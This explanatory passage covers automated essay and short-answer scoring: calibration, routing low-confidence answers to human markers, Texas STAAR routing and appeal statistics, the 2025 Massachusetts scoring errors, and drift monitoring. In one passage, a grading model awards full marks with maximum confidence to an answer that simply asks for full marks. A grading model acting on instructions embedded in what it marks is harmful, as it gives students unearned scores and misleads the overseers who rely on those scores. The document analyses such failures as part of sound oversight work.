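A university that repeats the trial should compare the old and new marks essay by essay. If the old and new versions each put 120 of 200 essays in the right band, they could still differ on 40 essays, with 20 newly right and 20 newly wrong. The agreement rate would be the same, but different students would get the wrong grade. With 40 such changes, the margin of error on the difference between the two versions' agreement rates is about six percentage points, so equal results don't show that the new version is just as good.

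Corsi and colleagues warn that companies may also update a model without telling anyone. High repeatability makes such changes easier to detect. If a model normally gives identical marks 98% of the time, a university can have it re-mark the same 50 essays before each batch of real ones and expect about one mark to change. If ten change, the system has probably changed, and the university should repeat the full trial before using any more of its marks.

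The saved essays will eventually become a poor test, because students' writing changes and the essays may be included in a later model's training data, where nobody outside the company could detect them. Adding some newly written and marked essays to each trial helps with both problems.

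## Sending work the system is unsure of to human markers

An exam board can learn from tests and trials roughly how often its scoring engine will make mistakes, but it still has to release a score for every student. Many boards have the engine mark everything and then send some of the answers to human markers, whose scores replace the engine's. This is called routing, and it helps only if the answers sent to human markers include the ones the engine scored wrongly.

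Sending uncertain answers to human markers is a practice older than modern language models. According to *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), the scoring engine e-rater gives no score to answers that its checks identify as unscorable, and a second person reads an essay when the engine and the first human marker differ by too much. Another engine, the Intelligent Essay Assessor, estimates how accurately it can score each answer and passes the doubtful ones to people. In some research on short answers, the machine scored about half of the test answers after routing and made no serious errors on them. To repeat that result on a new exam, a board needs a confidence score that still reflects the machine's accuracy on the new answers.

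### Turning a model's output into a confidence score

Many markers calculate a number for each possible score and choose the score with the highest number. A standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the number for score $y$, and $T$, called the temperature, is normally 1. The confidence score is the largest of the probabilities. Suppose the numbers for scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 2, 6 and 1. The marker gives a 2 with 97% confidence. If the developers raise $T$ to 2, the score is still 2 but the confidence falls to 79%.

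Developers adjust the temperature because the raw probabilities are often far too high. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, fine-tuned a language model to mark short exam answers and found that its confidence was close to 99% even when the grade was wrong. To correct this, they ran the model on answers that people had already graded and sorted the results into groups by confidence. They then calculated

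$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{share right}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. If the model gives 100 answers a confidence of about 90% and gets 70 of them right, that group has a gap of 20 points. The researchers chose the temperature with the smallest error. A confidence score with a small error of this kind is said to be calibrated.

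With calibrated confidence scores, the board can set a threshold and send everything below it to human markers. On three collections of short answers, the system could mark between 35% and 65% of them while keeping a QWK of at least 0.80 with the human grades, and teachers had to mark the rest.

A developer can also get a confidence score by running the model several times and counting how often it gives the same answer, which multiplies the cost, or by asking a language model how sure it is. OpRaise's three models reported nearly the same confidence for every essay, so a threshold on those reports would have been useless. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) points out that most research on routing short answers used older, smaller language models, and that there is little work on the confidence of large ones.

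### Why confidence can be high far from the training data

Imagine a model that decides whether an essay passes from one feature, $x$, which is the essay's length compared with the average. Its developers trained it on essays with $x$ between −2 and 2, and it learned that

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 2x$$

where $p$ is the probability of a pass.

| $x$ | Log-odds | Probability of a pass |
|---|---|---|
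| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 98% |
| 10 | 20 | 99.9999998% |

No training essay was near $x = 10$. A student who hands in something that long may have pasted in a textbook chapter, and human markers might fail every such essay, or they might pass every one. The training data are the same in both cases, so the model is the same, and it gives a pass with near-certainty either way. Its confidence depends on how far an essay is from the dividing line at $x = 0$, and a very strange essay can be very far from it.

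Changing the temperature doesn't solve the problem. With $T$ at 2, the probability at $x = 10$ is still 99.995%. To bring it down to 60%, the developers would need a temperature of about 50, which would also reduce the probability at $x = 2$ from 98% to 52%. The model would then be useless on ordinary essays, and the developers may never see the unusual essay that the change was meant to handle.

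Training several models and checking whether they agree might not help either. Suppose three models learn slopes of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. All three are almost certain at $x = 10$. If the developers add more essays between −2 and 2, the slopes get closer together and the models agree even more, although the new essays contain no information about $x = 10$. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As its training set grew, a measure of uncertainty about the model's weights became worse at picking out unfamiliar pictures. Disagreement is more useful when training can produce models with different rules, like the length model and the argument model, but whether the developers get both depends on luck.

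Real language models have many more features than this one, but they can fail in the same way. Li and colleagues tested a model that was 96.3% accurate at judging whether one sentence implies another. They set a confidence threshold that 95% of familiar sentence pairs passed, but more than 95% and 92% of the pairs in two other collections passed it too. Across 14 image classifiers, an average of over 60% of unfamiliar pictures passed a threshold set the same way.

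### Detectors of unfamiliar input

A board could try to detect unfamiliar essays directly instead of relying on the system's confidence. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a detector scores each input and counts it as out-of-distribution if the score is above a threshold. Ideally, developers can add a detector to a finished model without retraining it.

One common score is an essay's distance from the training data. If the training essays are spread evenly between −2 and 2, their standard deviation is about 1.15, so an essay at $x = 10$ is nearly nine standard deviations from the average. A distance detector would flag it, even though the model's confidence is close to 100%.

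That works because the example has only one feature, and the essay is unusual in that feature. A language model has thousands of internal values, and the usual method adds up the squared distances over all of them. Suppose there are 100 independent features and an essay is four standard deviations from the average on one of them. An ordinary essay's total is about 100 and this one's is about 115, but roughly one ordinary essay in seven has a higher total than that. If the developers had known which feature mattered, they could have spotted the essay easily. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions for detecting one kind of unfamiliar picture, detection of that kind improved by more than ten points on average. But the directions that helped with one kind could make detection of others worse, so developers have to know in advance what they are looking for.

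Sometimes none of a model's features distinguish unfamiliar input from familiar input. Li and colleagues trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and its internal values for the two overlapped so much that a distance detector rated a dog as stranger than a familiar picture only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An essay engine that scores essays mainly by their words has the same weakness with shuffled sentences.

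A developer can also collect unfamiliar examples and train the model to put them in a separate "other" category. Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the "other" examples. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans in that category, but it often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. A developer can instead train the model to be uncertain about a wide range of strange pictures. In Li and colleagues' experiment, this method improved detection of unfamiliar pictures in most tests, but it lowered accuracy by more than ten points on altered versions of familiar pictures, which the model should have been able to classify.

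Larger models are better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, though progress is slow. Even the largest image model that Li and colleagues tested, trained on internet-scale data, could not fully separate familiar pictures from similar unfamiliar ones. Measuring an input's probability is not enough either, which is why the screen that caught nonsense essays would miss a memorised one.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

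Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar essays would make some mistakes when used to find wrong scores. Suppose an engine marks 1,000 essays, of which 100 are unfamiliar.

| | Right score | Wrong score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar essays | 810 | 90 |
| Unfamiliar essays | 80 | 20 |

The detector sends 100 essays to people, who correct 20 scores and confirm 80. The other 90 wrong scores go out to students. The engine is twice as likely to be wrong on an unfamiliar essay, but most of its mistakes are on familiar ones because there are so many more of them.

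Some of those mistakes have nothing to do with missing data. Hodge and colleagues describe a car that fails to learn a particular traffic sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. The training data contained the sign, so we shouldn't expect a detector of unfamiliar input to flag it. Other familiar inputs are ambiguous. Li and colleagues found that classifiers had such low confidence on ordinary test pictures containing several objects that a confidence threshold could barely separate these from unfamiliar pictures. In an exam, the equivalent is an essay on the border between a 3 and a 4. Sending it to a human marker is sensible, but the board shouldn't take the system's uncertainty as a sign that students have started writing differently.

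Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how well detectors predict failure itself. They gave a simulated robot arm tasks with objects moved from their usual places, and scored each detector by how often it rated a failed attempt as riskier than a successful one. A distance detector scored 0.78 on one set of tasks but 0.37, worse than guessing, on another with the same robot and the same kind of change. Their own method, which makes small random changes to the model's weights and measures how much its actions vary, scored 0.96 and 0.64. At 0.64, it would still miss many failures.

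A board can reasonably use both kinds of score. Low confidence identifies the borderline essays, and a distance or vocabulary check identifies some of the essays whose confidence scores have little basis.

### A trial on a university exam

In *CHiLLER*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of their system on a master's course in data mining. They first fine-tuned a language model on graded answers from 2021 to 2023. For the spring 2025 exam, they trained it further on 657 answers that the teacher had graded, set the temperature with another 139, and tested it on the remaining 180. Answers that the system graded with less than 50% confidence went to the teacher.

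| Threshold | Sent to the teacher | Large errors caught | Exact agreement on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 19 | 8 of 12 | 78.9% |
| 50% | 29 | 9 of 12 | 82.1% |
| 60% | 53 | 11 of 12 | 86.6% |

A large error is a grade at least two marks away from the teacher's. At the 50% threshold, the teacher would re-mark 16% of the test answers and catch three-quarters of the large errors, which is a good use of time. Small errors were harder to catch. The model's grade differed from the teacher's on 46 answers in all, and only 19 of those were among the 29 it sent back.

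The trial had only 12 large errors, so the true share caught could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The saving in work is smaller than it looks, because the teacher had graded 796 of the exam's 976 answers before the test began. Adding the 29 brings the total to 825, or 85% of the exam. In a course with 10,000 answers, grading 796 first would be a much smaller share of the work.

The researchers could not skip that preparation, because the model was overconfident on the new exam when they used a temperature set on earlier years of the same course. The subject and the university had not changed, so a board that moves a confidence threshold from one exam to another should expect at least as much trouble. They also found that a version of the model with too little training on the course gave full marks to an answer that only asked for full marks. It did so with maximum confidence, so routing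 by confidence would not have sent the answer to a human marker.

Keeping such a system up to date raises another difficulty. In their earlier study, Raikote and colleagues reset the temperature after each round using the answers the model had marked on its own. They could do this because people had already graded the whole collection. In a live exam, nobody has graded those answers, so the teacher would also have to mark a random sample of them.

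### The Texas reading tests of spring 2024

Texas routes answers on a far larger scale. In spring 2024 the state's engine processed 9,690,388 written answers from reading and writing tests for grades 3 to 8 and two high-school English courses. The answers were to 24 questions, 16 short-answer and eight essay. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

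The Texas Education Agency gives the number of answers that reached a person by each route.

| Route | Short answers | Essays | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 634,980 (9.8%) | 291,526 (9.0%) | 926,506 (9.6%) |
| Screening code | 103,508 (1.6%) | 118,963 (3.7%) | 222,471 (2.3%) |
| Low confidence | 1,056,934 (16.3%) | 531,613 (16.5%) | 1,588,547 (16.4%) |
| Total | 1,795,422 (27.8%) | 942,102 (29.2%) | 2,737,524 (28.2%) |

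The human markers don't see the engine's score, and their score is used instead of it. Two people mark every essay that reaches this stage, and if their scores are more than a point apart, an expert decides the score. Most short answers are read by one person.

Only the random route can show how often the engine is wrong when its confidence is high. If people read only the doubtful answers, no one would notice the confident mistakes, and the state would have no fair sample for retraining the engine.

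Screening codes pick out answers that look unusual. One code applies when much of an answer consists of words that were not in the training data, and people gave nearly all such answers a zero. Another applies when an essay's two model scores are far apart, or when a very short essay gets more than the minimum. Human scores for essays with the second code varied widely. In sixth grade, 48% got a zero for ideas and 14% got a 5 or a 6 out of 6. Giving every unusual essay a zero would have been very unfair to the students who wrote the good ones.

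For the low-confidence route, the developers train a separate statistical model on the held-out answers to predict, from patterns in the engine's output, whether the engine's score will match the human one. An answer goes to a person if confidence in its score is lower than for 90% of the held-out answers. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), these answers are often on the border between two scores.

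Two versions of the engine, one from before the live exam and one from after it, each applied this threshold, which is why the total exceeds 10%. If the live answers had resembled the held-out ones, the two versions together should have flagged at most about 20%. On the seventh-grade essay they sent 24.3% of answers to human markers, so at least one version must have flagged more than a tenth. The live essays may have differed from the held-out ones, or a few hundred held-out essays may be too few to place the threshold accurately.

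### Answers that get a zero without a human reader

Some screening codes give an answer a zero, and no person reads it unless someone asks for a rescore. These codes apply to blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", text mostly in Spanish, repeated text, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays in which 80% of the text exactly matches the passage, the question or the directions. They covered about 10% of all essays, or roughly 320,000, and nearly 16% of third-grade essays. The most common reasons were too few words (4.7% of essays) and copying (3.9%).

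Most of these zeros are probably right, since it is hard to develop an idea in eight words. The copying rule is more questionable. Human markers also have a code for copying, but it applies to an answer that "lacks any original writing". The program gives a zero to an essay that is four-fifths quotation and one-fifth the student's own argument, while a person might give it a point or two.

The state's agreement figures can't show how often this happens, because the program removes these answers before it draws the random sample, and the calculations leave out every answer with a code. A separate random sample of a few hundred automatic zeros would show this at little cost.

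Districts may also have misunderstood who reads such answers. In a March 2024 letter, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), the Texas Education Agency explained that December exam answers with very few words, copied text or another language went to trained human scorers. By the spring, the rule was to give those answers an automatic zero.

### How well the low-confidence route worked

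The engine's essay scores matched human scores much less often when its confidence was low. The figures below are the QWK between engine and human scores, first for the random sample and then for the low-confidence essays.

| Grade | Conventions, random | Conventions, low confidence | Ideas, random | Ideas, low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
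| 5 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

QWK ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 in the random sample and from 0.38 to 0.76 among the low-confidence essays. Part of the drop occurs because low-confidence essays have less varied scores, which lowers QWK. But exact agreement also fell, from an average of 58% to 38% for conventions and from 54% to 38% for ideas. Selecting essays by low confidence clearly picked out ones that the engine marks badly. These essays were also hard for people to mark, since the two human markers' exact agreement was 12 percentage points lower on them than in the random sample.

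It is a separate question how many of the engine's disagreements the route caught. The essay figures are difficult to combine, but for short answers a rough calculation is possible. In the random sample, the engine and the human score agreed on 87.1% of short answers. Among the 16.3% with low confidence, they agreed on 72.5%. For every 1,000 short answers, that gives:

| | Low confidence | Other answers | All |
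|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 163 | 837 | 1,000 |
| Engine and human disagree | 45 | 84 | 129 |
| Share that disagree | 27.5% | 10% | 12.9% |

Sending low-confidence answers to human markers caught 45 of the 129 disagreements with the system's scores (about 35%). Choosing 163 answers at random would have caught 21, about half as many. A person would still have given a different score to about 10% of the answers the system did not flag.

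The calculation is approximate. The two agreement rates are simple averages over 16 questions. The low-confidence group combines flags from both versions of the engine, but the agreement rates are for the retrained version only. The counts for the three routes add up exactly to the total, so the 16.3% seems to leave out low-confidence answers that were already in the random sample. If those answers were flagged at the same rate as the rest, the true share would be about 18%, and the route would have identified nearly 39% of the disagreements.

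Nor could any confidence score predict every disagreement, because two people marking the same short answers agreed on only 84.8% of them.

The average also hides a large difference between two kinds of question. Eight of the questions asked students to rewrite a sentence or two, for one point. The other eight tested reading, for up to two points. The same calculation for each kind gives:

| | Sentence rewriting | Reading |
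|---|---|---|
| Engine and human agree, all answers | 95.7% | 78.5% |
| Engine and human agree, low confidence | 84.7% | 60.4% |
| Share with low confidence | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Share of disagreements caught | 54% | 32% |
| Other answers that still disagree | 2% | 18% |
| Two humans agree | 93.9% | 75.8% |

Routing left few doubtful scores on the rewriting questions. On the reading questions, a person would have given a different score to nearly one in five of the answers that were not sent to human markers. To reduce that share, the state could raise the confidence threshold for reading questions, and it could lower the threshold for some of the others. On the ninth-grade rewriting question, for instance, the engine and people agreed on 95.1% of the low-confidence answers, so more than 70,000 human readings changed very little.

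Routing corrected some skewed scoring that didn't show in the overall averages. On the tenth-grade reading question, the engine's average was close to the human average in the random sample. Among low-confidence answers, however, the engine would have given an average of 1.17 out of 2, while people gave 1.41. On the third-grade reading question, the engine scored too high instead, averaging 1.34 against the human average of 1.15.

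### Results for groups of students

The agency also compared the engine with human markers for each of seven groups of students in the random sample. Emergent bilingual students are those still learning English. In the last column, a positive number means that the engine gave higher marks than the human markers did.

| Group | Reading answers, engine and human agree | Reading answers, two humans agree | Essay ideas, engine and human agree | Essay ideas, SMD |
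|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 78.5% | 75.3% | 52.0% | 0.04 |
| Male | 78.6% | 76.2% | 55.7% | 0.03 |
| Black | 78.8% | 75.5% | 56.8% | 0.03 |
| Latino | 78.4% | 75.6% | 55.0% | 0.03 |
| White | 78.1% | 75.7% | 50.8% | 0.02 |
| Economically disadvantaged | 78.5% | 75.6% | 56.2% | 0.03 |
| Emergent bilingual | 78.4% | 75.6% | 57.3% | 0.04 |

The differences are small, but each question had thousands of answers from every group, so chance is not much of a concern. The engine failed the state's criteria only on the tenth-grade reading question. On that question, two human markers agreed on 83.6% of emergent bilingual students' answers, but the engine matched the human score on only 77.8%. The gap for male students was almost as large.

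This is good evidence against a general bias for or against any of these groups. It is weaker evidence about the strongest and weakest writers in each group, because the state did not break the results down by human score. Doing so revealed the differences between language groups in Gayed's test.

The group results also leave out the automatic zeros and the low-confidence route. A rule against Spanish or copied text could easily affect bilingual students more than others, and the state could check this using records it already has.

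### Retraining on the live exam

The engine first learned from field tests, in which the state tries out questions without counting the results. The Texas Tribune reported a training sample of 3,000 answers, each scored by humans in two rounds. The field test for all eight essay questions took place in 2022, two years before the exam.

The developers retrained the engine on answers from the random sample a few days after the exam ended. The agency has not published how closely the original engine's scores matched those of human markers on the live answers, so it is unclear how much the retraining improved its scoring.

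The developers couldn't wait for all the human scores, so they used the first to arrive, which covered 181,572 short answers (29% of the random sample) and 50,209 essays (17%). For the tenth-grade essay, they had scores for only 2,515 of 41,233 responses. Answers that arrive and get marked early may come from different schools than the rest.

Another flaw in the sample was that it consisted primarily of answers on which the two human markers had agreed, according to a footnote in the state's report. Those answers are easier to mark, so the engine had fewer borderline examples to train on, and its held-out results may look better than they should because the held-out answers come from the same sample. Average accuracy seems to have suffered little, since the results on the full random sample were close to the held-out ones. The imbalance was also slight for essays, where two people agreed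 on an average of about 68% of scores in the held-out set and 67% in the random sample, so the problem probably affected mainly the short answers.

The shortage of difficult cases matters more for the confidence scores. The developers fitted the confidence model to the same held-out answers they used to evaluate the engine, so it too learned from a sample with too few difficult cases. The sample was also small. The tenth-grade essay task had 376 held-out essays, and the lowest tenth, which sets the threshold, contains fewer than 38. This task also had the lowest QWK for low-confidence answers, 0.38, so human markers had good reason to read the essays that the system did flag.

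A confidence model fitted this way can estimate how often the engine matches people on essays like the held-out ones, but it has no examples to learn from for kinds of essay that the first few thousand students didn't write. The state could test the model on live data by taking the random-sample answers not used in retraining, sorting them into tenths by confidence, and counting how often the engine and human markers disagree in each tenth. If the most confident tenth contained many large errors, raising the confidence threshold could not fix them.

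A board can send some kinds of work to human markers before the engine scores anything, so it doesn't need a confidence score for them. Texas has people mark every answer on the Spanish version of its tests. A board could do the same for any recognisable kind of answer that the engine marked badly in the board's own trials, such as narrative essays or lab reports.

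## Checking scores after the system is in use

Stress tests and routing work best on problems that somebody has anticipated. Once scores go out, an exam board can also look for unexpected failures by having people re-mark a random sample, watching for changes in the essays and scores, letting teachers see the marked work, and hearing appeals.

### Marking a random sample twice

In random double-marking, people re-mark a random sample of essays without seeing the engine's scores. Because the sample is random, it includes essays that the engine scored with high confidence. On its random route, the Texas Education Agency uses the human scores to monitor the engine while marking is under way, and staff check both sets of results daily.

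Large drops in accuracy can be detected much sooner than small ones. Suppose an engine normally agrees with human markers on 70% of essays and the board double-marks 400 a day. Chance alone moves the daily rate by about 2.3 percentage points (one standard deviation), so a fall to 60% would stand out on the first day. To have a good chance of detecting a fall to 68%, the board would need about 4,100 double-marked essays. That would take about ten days, and the marking might be over by then.

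A board that watches many numbers also has to expect false alarms. With eight essay questions and two scores for each, as in Texas, there are 16 agreement rates to follow. If staff investigate any rate more than two standard deviations from normal, they will get a false alarm on about half of all days. At three standard deviations, they would get one about every 23 days, but they would miss more small drops.

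Double-marking can't show which side has changed. If this year's human markers are more lenient than last year's, the engine will look too harsh. To find out, the board can slip some of last year's essays into the human markers' pile and see whether they get higher scores than before. Double-marking also won't reveal a mistake that people and the engine share. If the people who scored the training essays undervalued essays written as dialogues, and this year's markers do too, the engine's scores will match theirs.

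In some exams, a person reads every essay. *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) explains that ACT, which runs an American college admissions test, began using its engine for one of the two scores on each international writing essay in 2022, and later did the same for other versions of the test. Massachusetts also uses an engine for one of the two scores on tenth-grade essays. If the engine badly misscores any student's essay, its score then conflicts with the human score. When people read only a 10% sample, nine out of ten such errors have no human score to compare with.

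### The Massachusetts errors of 2025

Massachusetts DESE, the state's education department, uses the engine to give essays in grades 3 to 8 their first score and has people re-mark 10% of them. In the summer of 2025, the department learned that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays had the wrong score. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that in mid-July a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some scores didn't fit the essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, found that one essay's score was off by one point and another's by two. A third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. After the state heard about the problem, its contractor, Cognia, investigated and arranged for the affected essays to be rescored.

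The state blamed a "temporary technical issue". That could be an ordinary software fault, so the case is not evidence that the engine failed on unfamiliar essays. But rare errors are hard to find whatever their cause, and here we know roughly how many there were. (The department said that one or two students were affected in each of 145 districts. That doesn't fit the total, since 1,400 essays in 145 districts is nearly ten each.)

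The errors affected a share $p$ of about 0.19% of essays, or one in 536. The chance that a random sample of $n$ essays contains at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For this to reach 95%, $n$ has to be about 1,600.

| Essays re-marked | Expected number with the error | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 17% |
| 500 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 1,600 | 3 | 95% |
| 75,000 | 140 | Almost 100% |

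The last row is a tenth of all the essays, about as many as the state's 10% check would cover. The check should therefore have included well over a hundred of the misscored essays, yet the department learned of the problem from a school.

One likely reason is that trained markers often disagree. Suppose an engine and a human marker ordinarily differ by two or more points on 3% of essays. In a sample of 1,600, that is about 48 essays, and three more would go unnoticed. In a sample of 75,000, 140 errors would raise the rate from 3% to at most 3.2%. A change of questions or markers could easily shift the rate by more. Some of the errors would also be too small to count towards it, since one of the Lowell essays was off by a single point.

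Looking at individual essays works better than looking at the average. Two trained markers seldom differ by six points out of seven. If a tenth of the 140 errors in the sample were as large as the worst one in Lowell, 14 essays would have had scores that far apart, and a supervisor could have read them all in little more than an hour. It isn't clear why this didn't happen. Perhaps nobody followed up the large gaps, or the fault changed scores after the human check. Crocker-Roberge suggested that human checks of 10% of essays might not be enough for high-stakes results. A larger sample would contain more of the errors, but someone would still have to distinguish them from ordinary disagreements.

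Running the engine on the same set of old essays each morning is a good way to catch faults that affect every essay, because the scores should never change. But it would probably miss this fault. If one essay in 536 is affected, a set of 50 has only a 9% chance of including an affected essay.

### Changes in the essays and in the scores

Drift is a change in the data, or in how well a system works on them, after the system goes into use. A board can look for drift in the essays without human marks by comparing features such as length, vocabulary and the share of blank answers with those of the training essays. Counting blank and off-topic answers could have revealed the change in Massachusetts tenth-graders' answers after the 2024 vote.

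One common measure of drift is the population stability index. Sort the essays into groups, let $p_b$ be the share of old essays in group $b$ and $q_b$ the share of new ones, and calculate

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_b (q_b - p_b)\,\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b}$$

Suppose 20% of last year's essays were short, 50% medium and 30% long, and this year the shares are 30%, 50% and 20%. The index is $0.1 \times \ln 1.5 + 0 + 0.1 \times \ln 1.5$, or about 0.08. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is a small change and one above 0.25 is a large one. That rule comes from credit scoring and isn't based on how well an engine marks essays. If the engine marks short essays badly, the rise in their share from 20% to 30% matters a great deal, even though the index is below 0.1.

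In a large exam, tests of statistical significance can flag changes that are too small to matter. With 100,000 essays a year, a rise in short essays from 20% to 20.5% is statistically significant, but it would hardly affect anyone. The board needs to know how accurately the engine scores each group before it can tell whether a change is worth worrying about.

Whoever runs the scoring system can avoid choosing which features to measure by training a separate program to tell old essays from new ones. If the program does no better than guessing on essays it wasn't trained on, it has found no difference between the two sets. If it does much better, people can read the essays it rates most likely to be new and try to work out what they have in common. Both sets have to answer the same essay question, because otherwise the program will learn to separate them by topic, such as recycling last year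 and school uniforms this year. Texas could compare answers from its field tests with answers to the same questions in the live exam.

None of these tests can detect when the correct score for the same essay changes, for example because of a new rubric. Changes in the scores themselves are easy to detect but hard to explain. When Texas first used its engine, in December 2023, zeros on the essay questions spiked. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that officials pointed to causes other than the engine, including the many students retaking the exam. Weaker students and a harsher engine would both produce more zeros. People could tell these causes apart by re-marking a random sample of the zeros.

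The different checks are more informative together. These are the likeliest explanations for some common combinations:

| Essays | Engine's scores | Agreement with people | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Steady | The students are different and the engine is coping |
| Changed | Steady | Lower | The engine is missing a real change in the writing |
| Steady | Changed | Lower | Somebody has changed the engine, or it has a fault |
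| Steady | Steady | Lower | The rubric or the human markers have changed |

Results from Texas in 2026 show how this can help. *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8* (Cave, 2026), written for a Texas teachers' association, reports that about half of the students got 0 out of 10 on the third-grade essay and nobody got a 9 or a 10. Cave questions the essay prompt, the rubric and the use of automated scoring. The scores alone can't show which is responsible, but people mark about a quarter of the answers in Texas, and their scores replace the engine's. If no student got a 9 or a 10, the human markers didn't award one either, in what must have been tens of thousands of essays. The missing top scores therefore probably have more to do with the prompt, the rubric or how the state trains its markers than with the engine alone. The zeros need a separate check, because the engine gives some of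 them without anyone reading the answer.

Score totals would not have revealed the Massachusetts errors. Even if all 1,400 essays had wrongly received a zero, the share of zeros would have risen by less than 0.2 percentage points. Results for each batch might have been more useful. If a batch of 500 essays normally has about 25 zeros and a fault adds 20, the total is about four standard deviations above normal. After it knew there was a problem, the department re-examined the spread of scores in randomly selected batches.

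### What teachers can notice

A teacher who has read a student's work all year can recognise a wrong score that looks normal to everyone else. A score of 0 isn't unusual in a state's data, but it is surprising for one of the best writers in a class. There are also many teachers, so each needs to find very few errors. Suppose the teachers in Massachusetts could see half of the essays, carefully read one in 20 of those, and noticed half of the errors in the ones they read. Each error would have only a 1.25% chance of being noticed, but if there were 1,400 errors, teachers would notice 17 or 18.

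One report can be enough to uncover a wider problem if the board treats it as a sign that other scores may be wrong. If the state had corrected only the three Lowell essays, nearly all of the 1,400 students would have kept the wrong score.

This check can miss errors because teachers look mainly at scores that seem too low. Few will report that a weak student did suspiciously well, and a school has no reason to, since high scores help its rating. A teacher is also unlikely to notice if the engine scores every good writer with a particular first language one point too low, because each score looks reasonable on its own.

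Schools also have to be able to see the essays. Massachusetts DESE's *Using MCAS Early Release Data* (2025), a training presentation for schools, said that about 50% of essays were released in grades 3 to 8 and 100% in high school. It asked schools to hold most problems until a reporting period from August 6 to 11, when many teachers are on holiday. It listed missing results, wrong student numbers and wrong attendance records, but did not mention essay scores that looked wrong. These instructions hardly covered the Lowell teacher's use of the early results.

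The Texas Education Agency (2025) announced that from spring 2026 schools could download written answers for a whole class, school or district at once. This makes it much easier to check them for odd scores, and may be one reason requests for rescoring rose sharply that year.

### Appeals in Texas

A Texas parent or district that doubts a score on a written answer can have a person mark it again. The request goes through the district, which pays $50 if the score doesn't improve, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*. Reviewers can raise a score but not lower it, as The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) explains. These are the figures for the spring reading tests:

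| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2,758 | 21,620 | 64,489 |
| Scores raised | Not reported | Nearly 6,200 by late July | More than 13,300 |
| Share raised | | About 29% | About 21% |

The 2024 figure may not be comparable with the others. Dallas told the newspaper that it alone had requested reviews of more than 4,600 answers that year, more than the state's total, so the two must have counted differently. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth in requests to districts learning from each other and from news coverage that they could ask for reviews. The falling share of raised scores fits this explanation, because districts that send in more tests will include weaker cases.

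Computers had originally given 58% of the scores that rose in 2026, and people had given the other 42%. This doesn't show that computers make more errors, because they give the final score to about three-quarters of written answers. If both kinds of score had been equally likely to rise, about 75% of the raised scores would have come from computers.

We can't conclude that people make more errors either. People mark the answers that the engine is unsure of, which are harder to score. The districts also chose which tests to send, and the published figures don't give the number of requests for each kind of score. The comparison depends on that number:

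| If computers had scored this share of the requests | Computer scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
| 75% | 16% | 35% |

The same 13,300 corrections could make either the computers or the people look worse.

A raised score doesn't prove that the first one was wrong. In the 2024 random sample, two human markers gave the same score on about 67% of their essay judgements. If the rest split evenly, a second marker would give a higher score about one time in six, even on essays chosen at random. The state raises those scores and leaves the others unchanged, so re-marking raises the average even when the original marking was fair. An official told a district superintendent something similar, saying that the changes reflected the variability of judging writing and that districts appeal mainly where they expect to gain.

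A Texas court accepted this kind of argument in July 2025, in a case several districts had brought over the state's testing. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a human marker agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". That is true, but ordinary disagreement doesn't easily explain that spring's third-grade results. About 70% of the tests that districts submitted for rescoring got a higher score. In Dallas, 85% of about 450 tests did, and nearly 40% rose by at least four points out of ten. Either many of the original scores were much too low or the rescorers were unusually generous.

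The state could find out whether the fault extends beyond the appealed essays by mixing a few hundred third-grade essays that nobody had appealed with some that districts had, and giving them to new markers who don't know which are which. If the new markers also scored the unappealed essays much higher than the engine had, the fault would affect the whole grade, including students whose districts never asked for a review.

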